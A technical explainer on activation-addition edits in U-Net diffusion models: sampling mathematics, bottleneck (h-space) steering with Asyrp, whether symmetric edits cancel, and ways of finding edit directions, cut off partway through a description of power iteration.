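# Activation addition in U-Net diffusion models: bottleneck edits, denoising timesteps and skip connections

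## How does a U-Net diffusion model make an image?

Activation addition changes what a trained neural network produces without changing its weights. It adds a vector to a layer's outputs (its activations) and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. In an image generator, the vector usually represents a visible attribute such as a smile, so adding it might make a face smile, and subtracting it might remove the smile.

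Much of the research on such edits uses diffusion models that contain a U-Net. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. The U-Net, the network that runs at each step, shrinks the image to a small feature map and then enlarges it again. Versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, use a U-Net, while many newer generators use a transformer instead.

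### Adding noise and learning to estimate it

Training starts from real images. Take an image $x_0$, which is just a long list of pixel values, and mix it with noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The noise $\epsilon$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn independently for each pixel value. The timestep $t$ runs from 0 to $T$ and sets the noise level. The number $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 at $t = 0$, where $x_t$ is the clean image, to almost 0 at $t = T$, where $x_t$ is almost pure noise.

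Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 timesteps, with the variance of the noise added per step rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule the image's weight $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ has already dropped to about 0.28 by $t = 500$, against 0.96 for the noise, and at $t = 1000$ it is about 0.006. (Their paper writes $\bar\alpha_t$ for the quantity that later work on editing writes as $\alpha_t$.)

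The training loop is short. Pick a random image, a random timestep and a random $\epsilon$, and compute $x_t$. Feed $x_t$ and $t$ to the network $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the weights, and adjust the weights to reduce the squared error

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2.$$

The network outputs an estimate of the noise, not a picture. Ho and colleagues also tried predicting the clean image directly, but early in their experiments this gave worse samples. The network uses the same weights at all 1,000 noise levels, so a given layer produces an activation at every timestep, each from a different input.

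### One step of sampling

Generation runs in the other direction, from a random $x_T$ down to $x_0$. The original sampler adds a little fresh noise at each of the 1,000 steps. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, derived a wider family of samplers that work with the same trained network. One member of the family, DDIM, adds no fresh noise at all. Its update is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t$$

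with

$$P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The names $P_t$ and $D_t$ come from *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2023). $P_t$ is the predicted clean image, obtained by solving the noising formula for $x_0$ and replacing the true noise with the network's estimate. $D_t$ is the direction term, which points back toward the current noisy image. It adds the estimated noise back at the slightly lower level for $t-1$. Each step therefore predicts the finished image and then moves most of the way back to the noisy one. Both terms use the same estimate, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$.

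The same change in that estimate moves $P_t$ much further at high timesteps than at low ones, because the formula multiplies the change by $\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$. On the schedule above, this factor is more than 150 at $t = 1000$, about 3.4 at $t = 500$ and about a third at $t = 100$. Ho and colleagues observed that large-scale features of the image appeared in $P_t$ first during generation, and details last.

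The sampler can skip many of the 1,000 timesteps. The training loss depends only on how noisy $x_t$ is at each $t$, not on how the image gets from one noise level to the next, so a sampler can go straight from $t = 500$ to $t = 480$, which raises the image's weight from about 0.28 to 0.31. Song and colleagues got samples comparable to those of 1,000-step models in 20 to 100 steps. On 64×64 photographs of faces, 20 steps of DDIM scored about the same as 100 steps of the noisy sampler on FID, a standard measure of how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. Those results are from 2020 and used small images, but step counts in this range became normal in the editing literature.

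DDIM adds no fresh noise during sampling, which matters more for image editing than its speed does. The starting noise $x_T$ completely determines the picture. If an experimenter runs the model twice from the same $x_T$, once with an added vector and once without, every difference between the two pictures comes from the vector. With the noisy sampler, this comparison works only if the experimenter also stores and reuses the noise from every step.

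### From a photograph back to its noise

To edit a real photograph this way, one first needs an $x_T$ that generates it. DDIM inversion finds one by running the deterministic sampler backwards, from the clean image up to the noise:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\,P_t + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

This inversion is approximate. Undoing a sampling step exactly requires the noise estimate at $x_{t+1}$, but $x_{t+1}$ is what the inversion step computes, so it uses the estimate at $x_t$ instead. The resulting error is small when neighbouring noise levels are close together and larger when the steps are large.

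Song and colleagues measured the reconstruction error on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs. They inverted test images, regenerated them with the same number of steps, and computed the mean squared error on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of roughly 12%, 3% and 1% of the full brightness range. A 10-step reconstruction therefore differs visibly from the original even without an edit.

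### Inside the U-Net

$\epsilon_\theta$ takes in a noisy image and a timestep and outputs a noise estimate the same size as the image. Activation addition changes the activations that the network computes between this input and output.

A U-Net's layers work on feature maps. A feature map is a grid of locations with a list of numbers at each one, and the length of that list is the number of channels. Kwon and colleagues diagram a U-Net for 256×256 colour images whose encoder, the shrinking half, has these sizes:

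| Height × width | Channels | Numbers in the map |
|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 (input image) | 3 | 196,608 |
| 256 × 256 | 128 | 8,388,608 |
| 128 × 128 | 128 | 2,097,152 |
| 64 × 64 | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 262,144 |
| 16 × 16 | 512 | 131,072 |
| 8 × 8 (bottleneck) | 512 | 32,768 |

At each size, the map passes through residual blocks, which apply small sliding filters (convolutions) and add the result to the block's input. Ho and colleagues used two blocks at each of six sizes. At 16×16 they added self-attention, a layer in which every location takes a weighted average over all the others. The network halves the map's height and width between sizes.

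The smallest map, called the bottleneck, holds a sixth as many numbers as the image. Each of its 64 locations corresponds to a 32×32 patch of pixels but can depend on a far larger area through the filters and attention layers. Researchers write $h_t$ for the bottleneck activation at timestep $t$ and call the space of these activations over all timesteps h-space.

The decoder mirrors the encoder. It repeatedly doubles the height and width until the map is back at 256×256, and a last convolution reduces the channels to three. The output must estimate 196,608 independent noise values, which the 32,768 numbers at the bottleneck cannot fully encode. Skip connections supply the missing information. Each one copies a feature map from the encoder to the decoder layer of the same height and width, where the network concatenates it with the decoder's own map. At 16×16, for example, 512 channels from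 the bottleneck side and 512 from the encoder make 1,024, and the next convolution mixes them. The noise estimate therefore depends on $x_t$ both through $h_t$ and through the skip connections. No skip connection feeds directly into the middle of the bottleneck, which is one reason Kwon and colleagues chose to edit there.

Ho and colleagues' network converts the timestep $t$ into a vector of sines and cosines at different frequencies and adds this vector inside every residual block, in both the encoder and the decoder. The same noisy image would therefore give different activations at every level for different values of $t$.

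### Latent diffusion and the prompt

Running this network on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported that the strongest pixel models of that time took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train, and observed that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people can't see. They therefore trained an autoencoder first. Its encoder compresses an image $x$ to a smaller grid $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an image that looks nearly the same. The diffusion model then works on $z$ alone. All the formulas above still hold with $z$ in place of $x$, except that $P_t$ is now a predicted clean code, which the decoder has to turn into an image.

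Stable Diffusion works this way. Its code is one eighth as high and wide as the picture, so a 512×512 picture becomes a 64×64 grid. *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) describes the U-Net of versions 1.4 to 2.1 as four encoder blocks, a bottleneck and four decoder blocks, with three skip connections from each encoder block, twelve in all. The encoder halves the grid's height and width between blocks, which shrinks it from 64×64 to 8×8. The bottleneck is therefore the same size as in the pixel model, but each location corresponds to a 64×64-pixel patch of the final picture. One of the skip connections that Schaerf and colleagues study carries 1,280 channels at 16×16, or about 328,000 numbers at every timestep.

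A prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). At several depths of the U-Net, a cross-attention layer then computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The rows of $Q$, called queries, come from the image features, one for each location in the grid. The rows of $K$ and $V$, called keys and values, come from the text, one of each per token. Learned matrices produce all three, and $d$ is the length of a query. The product $QK^{\top}$ gives a score for every pair of location and token, and the softmax turns each location's scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Each location then receives a weighted average of the value vectors, so a location whose query matches the key for "hat" gets mostly the value for "hat".

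On its own this conditioning tends to be weak, and text-to-image models usually strengthen it with classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed in 2021. At every step the sampler runs the U-Net twice, once with the encoded prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and extrapolates from one noise estimate through the other:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

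The update then uses $\hat\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon_\theta$. The prompt has no effect at a guidance scale of $w = 0$. Setting $w = 1$ gives the plain prompted estimate, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. Schaerf and colleagues use 50 steps and a scale of 7.5, so each image takes 100 U-Net evaluations, two per step.

### Adding a vector

The name "activation addition" comes from work on language models. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) changed what a model writes without training anything. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one chosen layer, and subtracted one set from the other to get a steering vector. They then added a multiple of this vector at the same layer while the model ran on an ordinary prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult,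 and the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

In symbols, the whole intervention is

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ the strength. (This $\alpha$, without a subscript, has nothing to do with the noise schedule $\alpha_t$.) Turner and colleagues chose the layer and the strength by trying many combinations. They typically used strengths between 3 and 15, and middle layers worked best. Image researchers had got there earlier in one respect: Turner and colleagues cite work from 2016 that put smiles on generated faces by moving a model's latent variables along a vector.

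To make one picture, a diffusion sampler runs the same network dozens of times, each time with a different input and noise level. An edit that adds $v$ at the bottleneck must therefore specify the timesteps as well as the layer. It must also specify the locations in the grid, because $v$ can be one list of 512 numbers repeated at all 64 positions of the bottleneck, or a full 8×8×512 map with different values for the mouth and the background. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) takes the most general view and treats the bottleneck activations from all timesteps as one object of size $T$×512×8×8. For a 50-step sampler, that is about 1.6 million numbers, any of which an edit may change.

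A vector added at one step changes that step's output, $x_{t-1}$, which is the input to the next step. It therefore changes every activation in the network at all later steps, including the encoder features that the skip connections copy, even if the vector is added only once.

With guidance, the U-Net runs twice per step, and the vector can be added to either run or both. Suppose the vector shifts the noise estimate by $\delta$ in each run that receives it. With $w = 7.5$, adding it to both runs shifts the guided estimate by $\delta$. Adding it only to the prompted run shifts the guided estimate by $7.5\,\delta$, and adding it only to the unprompted run shifts it by $-6.5\,\delta$, which pushes the image in the opposite direction. A reported strength is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which runs received the vector.

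Experimenters judge an edit by whether the attribute appeared and whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. They often check the attribute with CLIP, a pair of networks that map matching pictures and captions to nearby vectors. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between a picture's vector and a text's vector, and a higher value means a closer match. A directional variant compares the change in the picture's vector with the change from one caption's vector to another's, such as from "face" to "smiling face". Experimenters commonly check preservation with LPIPS, a distance between two images that compares their activations inside a pretrained vision network instead of their raw pixels. An LPIPS of zero means no difference. An edit that replaced the whole picture with a different smiling face would score well on CLIP similarity but badly on LPIPS.

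## What does adding a direction at the bottleneck do?

In 2023 Kwon and colleagues showed that adding a vector at the bottleneck of a frozen diffusion model can make a face smile, make a person look younger or turn a church into a department store. Their method, Asyrp ("asymmetric reverse process"), trains a small network to output the vector $\Delta h_t$ and changes the sampling update so that the vector affects $P_t$ but not $D_t$. Much later work on h-space starts from this method, although the changed update is probably less essential than Kwon and colleagues believed.

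### Learning a direction from two captions

The user describes the attribute with a pair of captions, such as "face" and "smiling face". Training turns directional CLIP similarity into a loss, where $\Delta T$ is the difference between the two captions' vectors and $\Delta I$ the difference between the edited and original pictures' vectors:

$$L_{\text{dir}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}$$

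The loss is 0 when the picture changes in the same direction as the caption, and 2 when it changes in the opposite direction. It ignores the size of the change, so Asyrp adds a second term that penalises pixel differences:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{CLIP}}\,L_{\text{dir}}\big(P_t^{\text{edit}}, P_t^{\text{source}}\big) + \lambda_{\text{recon}}\,\big|P_t^{\text{edit}} - P_t^{\text{source}}\big|$$

Both terms use the predicted clean image $P_t$ instead of the finished picture. This saves a lot of computation, because training can score an edit after a single step without running the rest of the sampler.

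For smiling, $\lambda_{\text{CLIP}}$ is 0.8 and $\lambda_{\text{recon}}$ is about 2.7. Kwon and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{recon}}$ to three times the CLIP similarity of the two captions, so less similar captions give a lower weight, which allows larger changes. For "human" and "painting in the style of Pixar", $\lambda_{\text{recon}}$ is 2.0.

In one experiment, Kwon and colleagues optimised a separate $\Delta h_t$ for every timestep, but this took many iterations and a carefully tuned learning rate. They usually trained a small network $f_t$ instead, which takes in $h_t$ and $t$ and outputs $\Delta h_t$. It consists of two 1×1 convolutions with 512 channels, with a normalisation and a nonlinearity between them. A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at one location without using neighbouring locations, so apart from the normalisation, $f_t$ computes the shift at each of the 64 bottleneck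 locations from the timestep and the 512 numbers at that location.

The training loop runs two samplers side by side from the same $x_T$, one with the edit and one without. At each edited timestep it computes both predicted images, evaluates the loss and updates $f_t$. One pass over 1,000 images with a 40-step sampler took about 20 minutes on three RTX 3090 graphics cards.

Kwon and colleagues started from inverted photographs for attributes close to the training data, such as a smile. For attributes further from it, such as "zombie", they started from random noise, which allowed larger changes but preserved less of the original picture.

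### The asymmetric update

To generate an edited image, the sampler computes two noise estimates from the same $x_t$, one with $\Delta h_t$ added to the bottleneck and one without. The edited estimate goes into $P_t$ and the ordinary one into $D_t$:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

If the vector adds a smile, $P_t$ shows a smiling face, and $D_t$ adds back the same noise as it would without the edit. The next state, $x_{t-1}$, is roughly a noisy picture of a smiling face, and the following step starts from there.

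To edit a real photograph, Kwon and colleagues first find $x_T$ by DDIM inversion. They apply the asymmetric update early in sampling, from $t = 1000$ to about $t = 513$ for a smile, and then sample normally. Over the last steps, from $t = 167$ for faces, they add fresh noise as the original sampler does. This removes some graininess, which they traced to DDIM rather than to the edit.

Asyrp worked on models of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits, with three U-Net variants. Some edits went beyond the training data. A model trained on photographs of celebrities produced Neanderthals and Pixar-style characters, and a dog model put smiles on poodles and Yorkshire terriers, which barely smile in its training photographs. Asyrp seldom changed the style of a picture or the objects around the main subject.

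### Which layer to edit

Kwon and colleagues first learned a shift for the U-Net's output, the noise estimate, using the same loss and asymmetric update that they later used at the bottleneck. This shift added a smile to the image they had optimised it for, but it distorted other images.

They then trained $f_t$ separately at different layers of the U-Net, numbered in the order they run, and retuned the loss weights for each layer. Layer 8 is the middle of the bottleneck, just before the decoder starts to enlarge the map.

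| Layer | Result of the edit |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Hardly any visible change |
| 7 | The intended change, but good loss weights were hard to find |
| 8 (h-space) | The best results |
| 9 | The intended change, but good loss weights were hard to find |
| 10 and later | Severe artifacts |

Kwon and colleagues made this comparison on training images and judged it by eye. Layers 7 and 9 also worked, so the comparison is stronger evidence for editing near the bottleneck than for choosing layer 8 over its neighbours.

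The same three researchers, Jeong, Kwon and Uh, later got a similar result with a different kind of edit. In *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (2024), they mixed the bottleneck activations of one image into the generation of another. The pictures broke down when they extended the mixing to layers 9 to 13, as the paper's supplement shows.

### One vector for many images

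A steering vector is most useful if it has the same effect on every image. To test whether $\Delta h_t$ does, Kwon and colleagues optimised it for a smile on a single photograph, then added it while regenerating photographs of other people, who also smiled in the resulting images.

Asyrp normally uses $f_t$ to compute a new shift for each image instead of adding one fixed vector, but the shifts turn out to be similar. When Kwon and colleagues averaged them over 20 images and added the average to new images, the results were almost identical to those from shifts computed for each image. Averaging over timesteps as well made little further difference.

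The effect was less uniform in a model trained on ImageNet, a large image collection covering many kinds of object. Kwon and colleagues found that a single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange had different bottleneck representations, and they had to collect similar images to find a usable direction. The results on faces may therefore be strong partly because the face photographs resemble each other.

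#### Scaling and combining

Multiplying $\Delta h_t$ by a larger number made the smile broader. Multiplying it by a negative number reduced the smile, although $f_t$ had not been trained with negative multipliers. Adding the vectors for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" gave a picture with all three attributes.

These tests show that the chosen attribute varies smoothly with strength, but not that everything else stays fixed. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) scaled Asyrp's smile vector from −2 to 2 and found that the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender changed as the smile grew.

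Asyrp's smile edit also seems to have made many faces stop looking like the same person. Similarity to the original photographs, measured with the face-recognition network ArcFace, averaged 0.943 for reconstructions without any edit and 0.238 after the smile edit. With Boundary Diffusion, a competing editing method, the similarity was 0.564.

He and colleagues also measured precision, dividing the average change in the target attribute by the average change in the others. For smiling, Asyrp scored 3.20, Boundary Diffusion 1.23 and their own method 4.47. So Asyrp changed the smile much more than the other labelled attributes, yet still lost most of the likeness. Such scores depend on the strength of each edit, and He and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but the pictures also show this loss of likeness.

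#### Random vectors

Kwon and colleagues also replaced the smile vector with a random one of the same length. The faces stayed realistic and changed only slightly. A random vector three times as long changed the pictures visibly in various ways, but they still looked realistic. When they instead added noise of comparable relative size to the U-Net's output, the pictures were badly distorted. This is probably because a change at the bottleneck passes through the whole decoder, which has learned to produce estimates for plausible images, whereas noise at the output goes straight into $P_t$.

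Haas and colleagues scaled their random vectors to the same length as meaningful directions found in the activations. Adding small multiples of these vectors again caused only minor changes, but at larger scales the image rapidly degraded. The two groups didn't use a common scale, so their results can both be right. Most shifts within some region around $h_t$ are harmless, but an edit can be large enough to leave that region.

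### Comparison with fine-tuning

The main rival in 2023 was DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole diffusion model for each attribute. Kwon and colleagues showed 80 people a total of 40 sets of images, each containing originals and the two methods' edits. The raters chose the picture with better quality, the one with the more natural attribute, and the one they preferred overall. This table gives the percentage who chose Asyrp:

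| Images | Quality | Attribute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, familiar attributes (smiling, sad) | 98.36% | 88.13% | 94.92% |
| Faces, unseen attributes (Pixar, Neanderthal) | 71.56% | 59.84% | 63.13% |
| Churches (department store, ancient, wooden) | 73.19% | 71.81% | 76.81% |

The widest margin, for smiling and sad, is less reliable than the other two. DiffusionCLIP's developers had not released trained models for those attributes, so Kwon and colleagues had to train the DiffusionCLIP models themselves. They report careful tuning, but an outsider's version of a method is often weaker than the original. The other two rows, covering unseen face attributes and churches, also favour Asyrp, and the developers had released trained models for both.

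An automatic comparison on 100 images per attribute was more mixed. Asyrp had the higher directional CLIP similarity for all eight attributes tested, for example 0.921 against 0.813 for smiling. Asyrp's training maximises a quantity close to this one, so a high score is weak evidence of a better picture.

Asyrp did worse on segmentation consistency. For this measure, a second network labels the regions of the picture (such as hair, skin and mouth) before and after the edit, and the score reflects how well the two sets of labels agree. DiffusionCLIP scored higher on all five face attributes:

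| Attribute | Asyrp | DiffusionCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 89.02% | 91.41% |
| Sad | 88.90% | 89.93% |
| Tanned | 85.71% | 92.85% |
| Pixar | 76.51% | 89.91% |
| Neanderthal | 79.03% | 81.23% |

On churches, Asyrp did better in two of three comparisons. Kwon and colleagues argue that lower scores can be a good sign, because DiffusionCLIP mostly changes colour and texture while a smile has to change the shape of the mouth. That's reasonable for smiles and cartoon characters, but it doesn't explain why Asyrp scored seven points lower on tanned faces, where only colour should change. The DiffusionCLIP figure for tanned faces comes from that method's own paper, so the test conditions may have differed a little. He and colleagues later found that Asyrp also changes identity and hair, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap.

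### Does a symmetric edit cancel itself out?

Asyrp's two noise estimates make sampling slower. One could instead add $\Delta h_t$, compute one noise estimate, and use it in both $P_t$ and $D_t$. Kwon and colleagues rejected this symmetric edit because of a theorem that its effects on the two terms cancel.

#### The theorem

Suppose the vector shifts the noise estimate by $\delta$. The formula for $P_t$ contains the noise estimate with a minus sign, and the formula for $D_t$ contains it with a plus sign. Let $\beta_t$ be the variance of the noise added in one training step, so that $\alpha_t = (1-\beta_t)\,\alpha_{t-1}$. Through $P_t$, the shift moves the next state by

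$$-\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,\delta = -\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\,\delta.$$

Through $D_t$, it moves it by $+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\delta$. The symmetric edit has both effects:

$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \left(\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}} - \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\right)\delta$$

When $\beta_t$ is tiny, $\alpha_{t-1}$ and $\alpha_t$ are almost equal and the bracket is close to zero. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the change is negligible. The table gives the size of the change as a multiple of $\delta$, at a noise level where $\alpha_t = 0.5$:

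| $\beta_t$ | $\delta$ in both terms | $\delta$ in $P_t$ only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.75 |

The proof gives 0.001 as an example of the largest $\beta_t$, but the schedule of Ho and colleagues goes up to 0.02. Samplers that skip timesteps take far larger steps, which makes the cancellation much less complete. In a 40-step sampler, for example, the jump from $t = 500$ to $t = 475$ is equivalent to a single step with $\beta_t \approx 0.22$.

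#### Small steps add up

Even with small steps, the conclusion doesn't follow. Collecting the terms of the ordinary DDIM update gives

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \left(\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}} - \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\right)\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The same bracket multiplies the network's entire noise estimate in an unedited step. With $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and $\beta_t = 0.01$, its weight is only 0.007, yet a thousand such steps turn noise into a photograph. If the bracket made $\delta$ negligible over a whole run, it would make the U-Net's output negligible too.

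The total shift is easy to compute if $\delta$ is the same at every step. The ratio of noise to image is $s_t = \sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$, and dividing $x_t$ by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ puts all timesteps on the scale of the clean image. On that scale, a symmetric edit contributes a shift of $-(s_t - s_{t-1})\,\delta$ at each step. The intermediate values of $s$ cancel in the sum, leaving only the first and last.

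With Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, $s_t$ is about 6.1 at $t = 600$ and 2.0 at $t = 400$. An edit between those timesteps therefore produces a total shift of about $4.1\,\delta$, whether the sampler takes 200 steps or 10. This calculation leaves out the U-Net's response to its changed input at later steps, which could strengthen or weaken the edit.

An asymmetric edit contributes $-s_t\,\delta$ at every step, with nothing subtracted. Over the same interval, this adds up to about $730\,\delta$ in 200 steps, or $38\,\delta$ in 10. For the same $\delta$, the asymmetric edit is therefore roughly 180 times as strong as the symmetric one with 200 steps, and 9 times as strong with 10. Its strength also depends on the number of steps, and Kwon and colleagues rescale $\Delta h_t$ when they change that number.

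However, the symmetric and asymmetric rules push the image in the same direction. When each step covers one timestep, the symmetric shift is about 1% of the asymmetric one at $t = 1000$ and 0.5% at $t = 500$. Because this ratio changes little over the range in which Asyrp edits faces, multiplying the vector by a constant should make a symmetric edit behave much like an asymmetric one.

#### What the experiments found

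Haas and colleagues injected their directions into both terms and still got changes of pose, age, gender and expression. When they compared this symmetric rule with Asyrp, Asyrp amplified the edits, but "simply adjusting the scale of the applied direction results in very similar edits". They used the symmetric rule for all the results in their main paper because it needs one pass through the U-Net per step instead of two.

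Their default sampler probably helped a little. It adds fresh noise at each step and reduces $D_t$ to compensate, so less of the edit cancels. In the example with $\beta_t = 0.01$, the symmetric shift is 0.014 instead of 0.007.

Kwon and colleagues also supported their claim with an experiment. When they added random noise to the estimate in both terms, the final image looked identical to an ordinary reconstruction. But this doesn't show what happens when a steering vector pushes consistently towards a smile, because random noise behaves differently. If the noise is fresh at each step, the shifts point in different directions and mostly cancel. 500 equal random shifts add up to only about 22 times the size of one, compared with 500 times for shifts in the same direction. The U-Net is also trained to remove random noise, so later steps would remove much of what was left.

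Later papers still rely on the original account. Jeong and colleagues cite the Asyrp paper for the claim that changing the bottleneck in both terms has a negligible effect. *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits only $P_t$ so that $D_t$ won't cancel the change.

Haas and colleagues have the stronger argument, since the algebra predicts what they saw. But they compare the rules using only example pictures, without scores, which doesn't show whether one rule has fewer side effects when both produce an equally broad smile. The saving in computation may also be smaller than a factor of two. Both of Asyrp's passes compute the same encoder features before the edit, so an implementation that stores them would need to repeat only the decoder half.

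The problem doesn't arise in a generator that makes its image in a single step. The output is $P_t$ itself, and $D_t$ is zero because no noise remains to add back. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) describes editing the bottleneck of such a model by blending in features from retrieved images. Without further training, the edit modestly improved how well the generated images matched their prompts.

### Later uses of the method

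*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) still applies the asymmetric rule, using a latent diffusion model to transfer an artist's style, a kind of global change that the original Asyrp seldom made. Sun and colleagues object that Asyrp needs a separately trained $f_t$ for each attribute. They instead train one shared network that takes a description of the desired change as input, and they rotate $h_t$ rather than adding to it, to preserve its length.

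*FLUID* (Park, Shaheryar and colleagues, 2025) makes use of the method's weakness at preserving identity. It replaces the face in a photograph with that of a person who doesn't exist, while trying to keep the age, gender and pose. Such pictures could be useful in medical case reports or research datasets, where the face should look natural but shouldn't identify anyone.

FLUID searches for a new $\Delta h$ for every photograph instead of using $f_t$. It starts from a small random vector and applies the asymmetric rule between $t = 600$ and $t = 400$. A face-recognition network measures how much the identity has changed, a second network checks 40 facial attributes, and a third term penalises changes outside the face. Park and colleagues compute these losses on the finished picture, so each update must pass gradients back through all 16 sampling steps. With 50 updates of up to three seconds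 each, one photograph can take about two and a half minutes on their older graphics card.

On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, plain addition of the vector gave an identity distance of 0.845, as measured by a face recognition network, where 0 means the same face. The apparent gender stayed the same in 88% of pictures and the age group in 69%. FAMS, a competing method, changed identity slightly more, with a distance of 0.856, but preserved apparent gender in only 43% of pictures.

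Park and colleagues also asked 25 graduate students to identify pictures altered by a generative model. The students flagged 38% of FLUID's pictures, the lowest rate among the methods tested and similar to the rate at which they wrongly flagged real photographs. The test used only pictures with high automatic quality scores, so it provides little evidence about typical or failed outputs.

The edits failed mostly on faces unlike those in the celebrity photographs the diffusion model was trained on. Infants gained adult features, and some faces from ethnic minorities became more stereotypically white. Glasses and jewellery often lost detail.

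## How are the directions found?

Asyrp needs a pair of captions and a separate training run for every attribute. Most other methods start from the bottleneck activations, which anyone with the model can record while it generates pictures. Some of these need labelled pictures. The others produce directions without names, so a person has to look at the edits to work out what each direction does.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces |
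|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Unlabelled generated images | Broad changes, such as pose and age |
| Singular vectors of the Jacobian | One image, optionally with a mask | Local changes, such as closing the eyes |
| Mean differences | Images with and without an attribute | One direction per label |
| Jointly trained directions | Random noise and a long training run | Up to 256 directions, most of them hard to interpret |
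| Sparse autoencoder with captions | Recorded activations, photographs and captions | A few features for each caption |

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a cloud of points and finds the line along which they vary most, then the line at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Haas and colleagues generated many random faces with a model trained on celebrity photographs and saved $h_t$ for every face at every timestep. For each timestep they treated the $n$ saved activations as points in a space of 32,768 dimensions. The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

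$$C_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_t^{(i)}-\bar h_t\big)\big(h_t^{(i)}-\bar h_t\big)^{\top},$$

where $\bar h_t$ is the average activation, and the component with the largest eigenvalue comes first.

Editing direction $j$ consists of the $j$-th component from every timestep, so each sampling step gets its own vector. These vectors are not guaranteed to produce the same change, because the components are ranked by variance separately at each timestep and their signs are arbitrary. On faces, the combined directions still gave clear changes of pose, age, apparent gender and smile, which suggests that the order of the leading components is fairly stable during sampling.

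The two leading components visibly changed pose and apparent gender, while Haas and colleagues' random vectors of the same length barely changed the face. A component's effect therefore doesn't come from its length alone. In 32,768 dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given component, and the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.006. A random vector of the same length therefore typically contains less than 1% of the pose direction.

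PCA tends to find attributes that vary a lot across the images and change many of the bottleneck's numbers. Closing the eyes does neither, and Haas and colleagues didn't find it among the components. The smile was the only local change they saw. The components were also harder to interpret in models trained on churches and bedrooms. Face datasets usually align the photographs to put the eyes and mouth in the same place, so a given bottleneck location describes the same part of every face. Photographs of bedrooms have no such common layout.

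### Directions that change one image the most

Haas and colleagues found more local edits by studying one image at a time. For a small vector $v$, the noise estimate changes by approximately $J_t v$, where

$$J_t = \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

is the Jacobian, a matrix whose columns describe how the output responds to each number in the bottleneck. The calculation holds $x_t$, and so the skip connections, fixed. Among all vectors of length 1, the one that changes the output most is the top right singular vector of $J_t$. The second singular vector changes it most among those at right angles to the first. The same vectors also change $P_t$ the most, because at a given timestep $P_t$ depends on the noise estimate only through a constant factor.

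For a 256×256 colour image, $J_t$ has 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns. Storing its 6.4 billion entries would take about 26 GB for a single timestep. Power iteration finds the top singular vectors without ever building the matrix:

1. Start with a random vector $v$.
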